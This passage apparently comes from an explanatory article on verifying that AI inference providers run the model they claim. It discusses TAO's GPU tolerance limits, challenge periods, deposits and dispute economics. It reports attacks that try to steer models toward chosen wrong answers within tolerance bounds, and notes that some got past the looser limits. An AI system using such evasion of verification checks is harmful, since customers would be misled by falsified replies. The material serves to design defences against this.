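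TAO measures how far honest results differ on four types of GPU and allows three times that difference for each operation. In 1,000 honest runs of each model tested, it raised no false disputes. Yao and colleagues tried to push three models towards chosen wrong answers without exceeding these limits, and none of their attempts succeeded. But enforcing the limits requires a committee vote. Without one, TAO relies on looser mathematical limits, and up to 2.4% of the attacks on Qwen3-8B got past those.

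If the weights are public, a provider can keep its normal model and settle disputes without cryptography, either by replaying the computation exactly or by allowing differences within a tolerance. The floating-point problem remains when the weights are secret, because the fast provers work only with integer models.

### False replies that nobody disputes

Customers often can't tell that a reply is false. Someone who asks a medical question usually doesn't know the answer and sees only one reply, so they might not notice a much less accurate model. A lower-precision copy of the right model is even harder to notice.

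Even inattentive customers can expose large-scale fraud. Suppose a service answers 100 million queries a day, falsifies 1% of them, and customers dispute one in every 1,000 false replies. That makes 1,000 justified disputes on the first day. But if an attacker falsifies only ten replies, the chance that anyone disputes one of them is about 1%.

Customers will also dispute replies that are genuine but wrong. If the right model makes a mistake in 10% of its replies and customers dispute one mistake in 1,000, an honest provider faces one dispute per 10,000 queries. At 100 million queries a day, it would make 10,000 proofs for about $720, and every proof would show that the committed model made the mistake. Charging customers for failed disputes would reduce the number of disputes, but it would also discourage customers whose suspicions are correct.

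### Acting before the dispute period ends

Challenge periods on blockchains typically last seven days, according to Chan and colleagues. Few people will wait a week for a chatbot's reply, so most will act on it while it can still be challenged. If the reply turns out to be false, taking the provider's deposit may not undo the harm.

A long challenge period also requires a larger deposit, because the provider can keep cheating until someone objects. If cheating saves the provider $80,000 a day and nobody objects for seven days, the deposit has to exceed $560,000. Dishonest challengers can cause further delay by raising one baseless dispute after another, though they lose a deposit each time.

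A shorter period reduces these problems but gives watchers less time to rerun queries and object. Chan and colleagues suggest making random checks more frequent as the value at stake rises. A 1-cent query would get none, while a $1,000 automated trade would be proved every time, without waiting for a dispute.

In 2024, Conway and colleagues argued that an optimistic scheme could settle a result sooner than a cryptographic proof, because proving a large model might take longer than the challenge period. At least for models of about 30 billion parameters, proving now takes much less time than a seven-day challenge period. Sable proves the 4,608-token request in less than two minutes.
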